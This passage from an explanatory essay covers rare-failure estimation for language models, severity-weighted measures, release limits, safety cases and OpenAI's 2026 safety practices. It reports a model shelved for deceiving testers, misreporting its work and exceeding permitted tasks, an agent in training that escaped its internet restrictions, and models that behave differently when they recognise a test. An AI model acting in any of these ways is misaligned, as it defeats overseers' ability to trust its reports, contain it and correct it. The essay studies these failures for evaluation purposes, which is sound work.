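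When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method did best because its estimates tend to be too high. A developer who needs to avoid false reassurance might sensibly prefer the recombination method even where it is less accurate.

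The reference probabilities are also uncertain for events as rare as 1 in a billion. Even 4.3 billion runs produce only about four examples, so the standard error is nearly half the estimate. Some activations the new method finds may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate.

### From single words to longer answers

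Longer answers make importance sampling harder, because an answer's weight is the product of the weights of its tokens. If the tested model gives each of 100 tokens 1.1 times the probability that the substitute does, the answer's weight is 1.1^100, or about 14,000, and a few such answers can dominate the estimate.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested a method for estimating the probabilities of rare events. They used more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as 1 in a billion. The events, such as certain tokens appearing in the output, came from two small models, GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. For one group of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the work of preparing the substitute.

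Averages can hide an occasional very large error, so Yang and colleagues also reported the error that 95% of repeated runs stayed within. With 128 samples per estimate, this 95% bound averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16, for GPT-2 on events rarer than 1 in 10 million. In their tests, the sampling method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, which changes existing outputs step by step, never reached events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

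In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without a substitute. Their method regularly shifts sampling effort towards half-written answers that seem likely to end in the rare event. They report that it is more efficient and reliable than direct sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models.

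| Study | What the researchers varied | What counted as the event |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Prompts | Mostly one fixed sentence or keyword; also sampled answers and multiple-choice options |
| Angell and colleagues | Answers to a fixed prompt | A whole answer that a grader judged harmful, flattering or invented |
| Uesato and colleagues | Starting situations | A crash or fall in a complete simulated run |
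| Wu and Hilton | Random strings of tokens | A single token |
| Parulekar and Liu | Random strings of tokens, through their activations | A single token |
| Yang and colleagues | Outputs for a fixed prompt | A checkable feature of the whole output |

None of the language-model experiments in the table covers a multi-turn conversation or an agent using real tools. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations but did not test it. It multiplies the weights of all the model's turns and uses another program to play the user. The weights would vary even more than they do for a single answer, and the result would depend on how realistically the program played the user. These methods are still far from able to handle the long delusional conversations in Claude's traffic.

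### Assumptions behind the estimates

An estimate applies to the distribution of prompts that the tester sampled. Jones and colleagues assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt. In the worked example, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts fails about once in 60 answers. If someone posts that prompt online and people send it 300 times, the chance of at least one failure is over 99%. The original forecast counted that prompt only once. Jones and colleagues suggest updating forecasts during deployment, which would reveal such a change after it had begun.

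Wu and Hilton propose testing on a distribution so broad that it gives some probability to any input the model might receive. This would cover situations that ordinary test prompts miss. But the result would no longer measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, and catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that the model's response to a meaningless input could never qualify by accident.

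Extrapolation also requires the tail to continue as fitted, and it may not if a hidden cue triggers failures. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 10% of answers to prompts that mention fishing, much like the model trained on poisonous fish recipes, and that 1 prompt in 20,000 mentions it. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none of these. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary prompts, and a line fitted to them would not reflect the risk from fishing prompts. Yet 100,000 deployment prompts would include about five that mention fishing, with a 40% chance that at least one leads to a failure.

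Importance sampling can also give too low an estimate if the substitute model it samples from seldom produces the failure that matters most. A low estimate is therefore harder to trust than a high one, since it may only mean that the method missed that failure. The tester can confirm a high estimate by sampling the original model, as Angell and colleagues did with the reworded requests.

Every estimate measures the probability that the grader will flag an answer, rightly or wrongly. Reweighting can make the grader's mistakes more damaging. Suppose the tested model gives a harmless refusal twice as often as the substitute does, so the refusal has a weight of 2. If the grader wrongly flags it once in 1,000 samples, the mistake adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is 20 times a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000. With a properly chosen substitute, real failures have very small weights, so people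 should check any flagged answer with a large weight.

Finally, a tester has to define a failure before estimating its probability. The definition can be fairly loose. Wu and Hilton suggest that "writes buggy code" could mean that another model finds a bug when asked. But a tester who had never thought of calculator hacking could not have estimated its probability.

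## Measures and release rules that give weight to severe failures

A tester who knows how often a model fails still has to decide how much each failure should count against it. One option is to compute a single score that weights failures by severity. Another is to limit how often each kind of severe failure may occur, and use the win rate only to choose between models that stay within all the limits.

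### Four measures of the same two models

Suppose raters score the loss to the user in every conversation. Model A makes a small mistake, with a loss of 1 unit, in 1% of conversations, and a severe one, with a loss of 10,000 units, in 1 conversation out of 100,000. Its other conversations have no loss. Model B makes small mistakes twice as often but never makes a severe one. A would probably have a slightly higher win rate, because voters would see B's extra small mistakes much more often than A's severe one.

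Expected loss is the sum of each outcome's probability times its severity. A's expected loss is 0.01 × 1 + 0.00001 × 10,000 = 0.11, and the severe failure accounts for 0.10 of that. B's expected loss is 0.02.

A high quantile is the loss that a stated share of conversations does not exceed. Banks call this measure "value at risk". It does not measure how large the losses above that level are. The 99.9% quantile is 1 for both models, and it would still be 1 for A if the severe failure caused a loss of a billion units.

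Conditional value at risk (CVaR) corrects this by taking the mean loss in the worst stated share of cases. In a million conversations with A, the worst 0.1% consists of 10 severe failures and 990 small mistakes. Their total loss is 100,990, so the mean is about 101. For B it is 1. The general formula is

CVaR = t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / α

where L is the loss, α is the chosen share and t is the loss at which that share begins. With α = 0.001 and t = 1, A's result is 1 + (0.00001 × 9,999)/0.001, or 100.99. The result depends heavily on α. For the worst 1% of A's conversations it is about 11, for the worst 0.001% it is 10,000, and for all of them it equals the expected loss.

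The fourth measure is the probability of at least one severe failure in a deployment of a given number of conversations. For A this is 63% at 100,000 conversations and 99.995% at a million. It requires only a definition of "severe", not a severity scale, but it is close to 100% for any model expected to fail more than a few times, so it is nearly the same for ten expected failures as for ten thousand.

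| Measure | Model A | Model B | Usual result for A from 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.11 | 0.02 | About 0.01 |
| 99.9% quantile | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | About 101 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a severe failure in 100,000 conversations | 63% | 0 | No failure seen |

A sample of 10,000 conversations has a 90% chance of containing no severe failure. A tester who compares the two models' expected losses on samples of that size will therefore choose A, the more dangerous one, about nine times out of ten. If the sample does contain a severe failure, A's measured expected loss and CVaR will both be roughly ten times too high.

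The ranking also depends on the severity scale. By expected loss, A is worse than B only if its severe failure is rated above 1,000 units. By CVaR for the worst 0.1%, A is worse at any rating above 1, so the ranking depends less on the exact rating, though the size of the gap still depends on it. Votes can't provide these ratings, so raters have to score the harm itself accurately, on one scale for all prompts. If they mistakenly gave the top rating to 1 harmless conversation in 100,000, they would almost double A's expected loss.

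Changing the measure therefore does not remove the need for large samples, targeted tests or the tail estimators described above. A target based on exposure can require an especially large sample. To keep the chance of any failure in a deployment of N conversations below 5%, the failure rate per conversation must be below about 0.051/N. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 58N test conversations with no failures.

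### Limits and vetoes

In a weighted average, a large enough improvement elsewhere can make up for any failure. A limit prevents this. The developer names a severe failure, sets the highest rate it will accept, and rejects any model that it can't show to be below that rate. A model passes if

Uⱼ ≤ ℓⱼ for every severe failure j

where ℓⱼ is the limit and Uⱼ is the upper confidence bound on the failure rate. The developer can then choose the passing model with the highest win rate. The win rate still matters, because a model that refused every request would pass every limit of this kind.

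Limits also require a judgement about severity. If a developer accepts an average loss of at most 0.01 units per conversation from any one type of failure, a failure that causes a loss of 10,000 units gets a limit of 1 in a million conversations. Limits have the advantage that the developer can make this judgement before seeing the results, and outsiders can check whether the model met them.

Requiring a model to stay under many limits doesn't make it easier for a dangerous one to get through. If each test uses 95% confidence, a model that exceeds any one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, however well it does on the others. But a developer that keeps submitting new versions can get a dangerous one through by luck. If 20 versions are each just over a limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

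Good models can also fail to meet a release rule. Suppose a model's true failure rate is a tenth of the limit in each of ten categories of severe failure, and the developer runs just enough tests per category for a model with no failures to pass. The model has a 74% chance of passing each category, but only about a 5% chance of passing all ten if the results are independent. With about twice as many tests, the developer can allow up to two failures per category at the same confidence, which raises the model's chance of passing all ten to about 77%. A developer that can't run the extra tests will be tempted to loosen the limits.

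### Training with limits

Developers can apply the same ideas during training. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a preference model on the first set of judgements and a cost model on the second. The annotators also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, which gave the cost model a zero point that comparisons alone could not supply. Training then raised the expected helpfulness score while keeping the expected cost below a limit:

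maximise E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ 0

where R is the helpfulness score and C is the cost. To enforce the limit, the training program adds a penalty for cost that grows while the limit is exceeded and shrinks once the model is within it.

After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%, and people rated the final model as more helpful. These are early results with a small model that started with little safety training.

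*Safe RLHF* limits the average cost of a model's answers, so safe answers can still offset a dangerous one. If 999 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 900, the average is about −0.1 and the model is within the limit.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues used CVaR as the training objective in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025). Training starts on all of the model's answers and gradually concentrates on the lowest-scoring ones. The researchers reported less toxic output on difficult prompts, and the model could still do its writing tasks. But training can only concentrate on bad answers that the model produces. With 1,000 answers in a batch, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers would appear in about one batch out of 100.

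*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, adds a test after training. The researchers trained the model under a pessimistic version of the cost limit, then used separate data to check whether an upper confidence bound on the cost was within the actual limit. The test accounts for sampling error, but it bounds only the average cost and covers only harms that the cost model detects.

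### OpenAI's release rules

OpenAI's earliest published limits were based on what a model could do, not how often it failed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse CEO decisions* describes the rules from December 2023. A team would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in areas such as cyberattacks and nuclear threats, and OpenAI would release only models rated low or medium. The board could reverse the executives' decision.

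Before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches the High capability level, its later *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Because "sufficiently" isn't a numerical threshold, an outsider can't test whether a model has met the requirement.

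Until 2025, OpenAI had no equivalent rule for ordinary misbehaviour. It tested for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress, not to block launches. After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that deception, hallucination, reliability and personality could each block a release. It committed to acting on indirect measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", and planned an opt-in early test phase in which users could give direct feedback. This veto has no numerical limit, so OpenAI can use it against a problem nobody has measured, but outsiders cannot know how strong a tester's objection must be.

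In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release the following month, because of the model's behaviour. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's tests, and in some tests gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user.

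The model had improved in other ways. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it was less likely to become "lazy" when a task got difficult, and OpenAI faced a choice between persistence and staying within authorised limits. In a single average score, the gain in persistence might have offset the unauthorised actions. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work to users.

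Neither Rai nor Mint gives a failure rate or a numerical limit. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision to hold back the model as part of the normal course of business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a model whose misbehaviour is common enough to show up in its tests, but it is no evidence that those tests would catch a failure with a rate of one in a million.

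### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. In its sketches of such arguments, Anthropic adopts the UK AI Safety Institute's definition, which requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given environment". Anthropic adds that the conclusion should ideally be a bound on the probability of catastrophe, although a mathematical guarantee is probably infeasible. A win rate from an arena could support at most a small part of such a case, since it gives no bound on any harm and often comes from an environment other than the one the case covers.

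The argument doesn't have to rest on the model's record in tests. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument:

- The model is incapable of causing a catastrophe.
- Controls would stop it from causing one.
- It is trustworthy despite being capable.
- Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

A developer might use the first argument for a weak model even if it often gives bad answers, but would need another argument for a model that can break into computer systems.

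On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for its own safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documents should be required to continue any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. The paper calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

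Under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds that block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They should also store records of what agents do that nobody can alter. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and that any one of them should be able to stop the training run. If nobody responds to an urgent safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

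These guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, so they don't set an acceptable rate of dangerous medical advice to ChatGPT's users. By November, however, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

thezvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also wanted developers to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it. This would help with the problem of sample size. If safeguards stop 99 out of 100 attempts, counting every attempt gives a tester 100 times as many events to learn from.

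### Should a severity-weighted average decide?

The best argument for a single average is that limits on severe failures can block a model that would do more good than harm. Suppose a new model gives better emergency advice than the old one and prevents 50 deaths per billion conversations, but also causes 2 deaths that the old one would not have caused. A limit of 1 such death per billion would block its release, and 48 more people would die per billion conversations than if it had been released. Expected loss, weighted by real usage, counts both effects. On this view, a win rate is flawed because it leaves out severity, and a developer can fix it by adding severity ratings and matching the mix of prompts to real usage.

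OpenAI's experience offers some practical support for paying attention to that mix. After its long-running agents misbehaved, OpenAI built tests from the failures it had observed and found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in production. Because the tests were adversarial, this result is better evidence for using realistic test situations than for using a random sample of ordinary use.

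The figures of 50 and 2 deaths would also be hard to obtain. At a rate of 2 in a billion, a tester would see an average of one death per 500 million conversations. The developer would be weighing a benefit it could perhaps measure against a harm it could only guess at, with a commercial reason to guess low. The people who died might not be the ones who would have benefited, and an average does not account for this.

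### Should severe failures have separate limits?

Separate limits on severe failures keep precise measurements of common behavior from hiding how poorly the rare failures have been measured. For example, a developer may know a model's win rate to within half a point but have almost no information about how often it gives lethal advice. That gap is easy to overlook in a combined score, but under a separate limit the model fails until someone has run enough tests to show that it meets the limit.

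A supporter of averages can reply that the limit on deaths in the emergency example should apply to all deaths, including those that the old model fails to prevent. This is a good reply, but it gives up part of the protection, because a model could then cause a new kind of death as long as it prevented more deaths of another kind. Deciding whether that is acceptable requires an ethical judgment that neither measure can provide.

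In practice, limits also cover only the failures on the developer's list, and thezvi worries about OpenAI's guidelines relying on such a list. A person with a veto can object to something that isn't on it, so he favours many veto points, ideally including the board and technical staff as well as senior managers. But more vetoes mean more false alarms. If each of five reviewers would independently block a good model 10% of the time, the group would block it 41% of the time. That rate may be reasonable for a model that can attack computer networks, but it would be high for a minor update to a writing assistant.

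### Can any test of outputs be enough?

Both averages and limits assume that a model behaves in tests as it would in use, which may not be true of a model with evaluation awareness. Suppose such a model mistakes a test for real use 1% of the time and misbehaves only when it thinks the situation is real. If it passes 300,000 tests without a failure, only about 3,000 of them show how it behaves in use, so the results rule out failure rates above 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100,000. If it recognises every test, the results don't rule out any failure rate in use. People who take this possibility seriously want evidence about how the model works, or safeguards that limit the damage whatever it does.

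OpenAI has begun to collect such evidence. In November 2026 it gave four outside organisations access to its models and research systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse models during training, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers.

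thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it in internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims still depend on observed behaviour. The other two would be more useful against a model that hides its intentions, but only if assessors can find what they are looking for in the training data and the model's reasoning.

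What outsiders learn will also depend partly on OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. thezvi considers Apollo's access valuable but says it falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Containment doesn't require anyone to understand the model. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. But Mint reports that on 20 September 2026 an agent in training got around the internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Containment also does little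 to prevent harm from the answer itself, such as a wrong dose in a reply to a patient.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that people could lose control even of a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they understand. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they propose common limits on capability, and developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each limit. The main measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

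This argument is strongest for capable agents that might hide what they are doing. It applies much less to a model that gives a wrong dose because it has learned the wrong number, since that model would probably make the same mistake in tests. For that kind of failure, separate limits and enough well-chosen tests can provide good evidence. A severity-weighted average can then help choose among the models that pass.

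### What a safety claim based on preference data would have to state

Preference comparisons could contribute to such tests, because each one produces a transcript that somebody can check for a specific failure. Suppose a developer has 30,000 independent comparisons between a new model and an old one, drawn at random from users' conversations. The new model wins 55%. A grader reads all 30,000 of its answers and flags none as recommending a dangerous dose of medicine. To base a safety claim on this result, the developer would have to state six things.

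| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure | An answer that recommends a dose high enough to cause serious injury |
| Prompts | 30,000 random conversations from logged-in adults in one month, excluding business accounts |
| Exposure | 10 million conversations of the same kind over the next three months |
| Bound | No more than 1 failure in 9,000 conversations, or about 1,100 over the period |
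| Confidence | At least 90% |
| Grader error | The grader caught 95 of 100 known failures, so it probably catches at least 90% |

If the grader caught every failure, the rule of three would bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000. Allowing for a grader that catches only 90% raises the bound to 1 in 9,000. The overall confidence is 90% instead of 95% because the estimates of the failure rate and of the share of failures the grader catches each have a 5% chance of being wrong. The 100 known failures also have to resemble those the new model would produce. If they are all obvious overdoses, the grader may miss subtler ones much more often.

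The bound would be the same if the win rate, which isn't in the table, were 45% instead of 55%. The developer has to decide separately whether 1,100 dangerous answers in three months would be acceptable. If its limit were 10, it would need about 3.3 million conversations without a dangerous answer, or a targeted sample of questions about medicines and a reliable estimate of how often people ask them.
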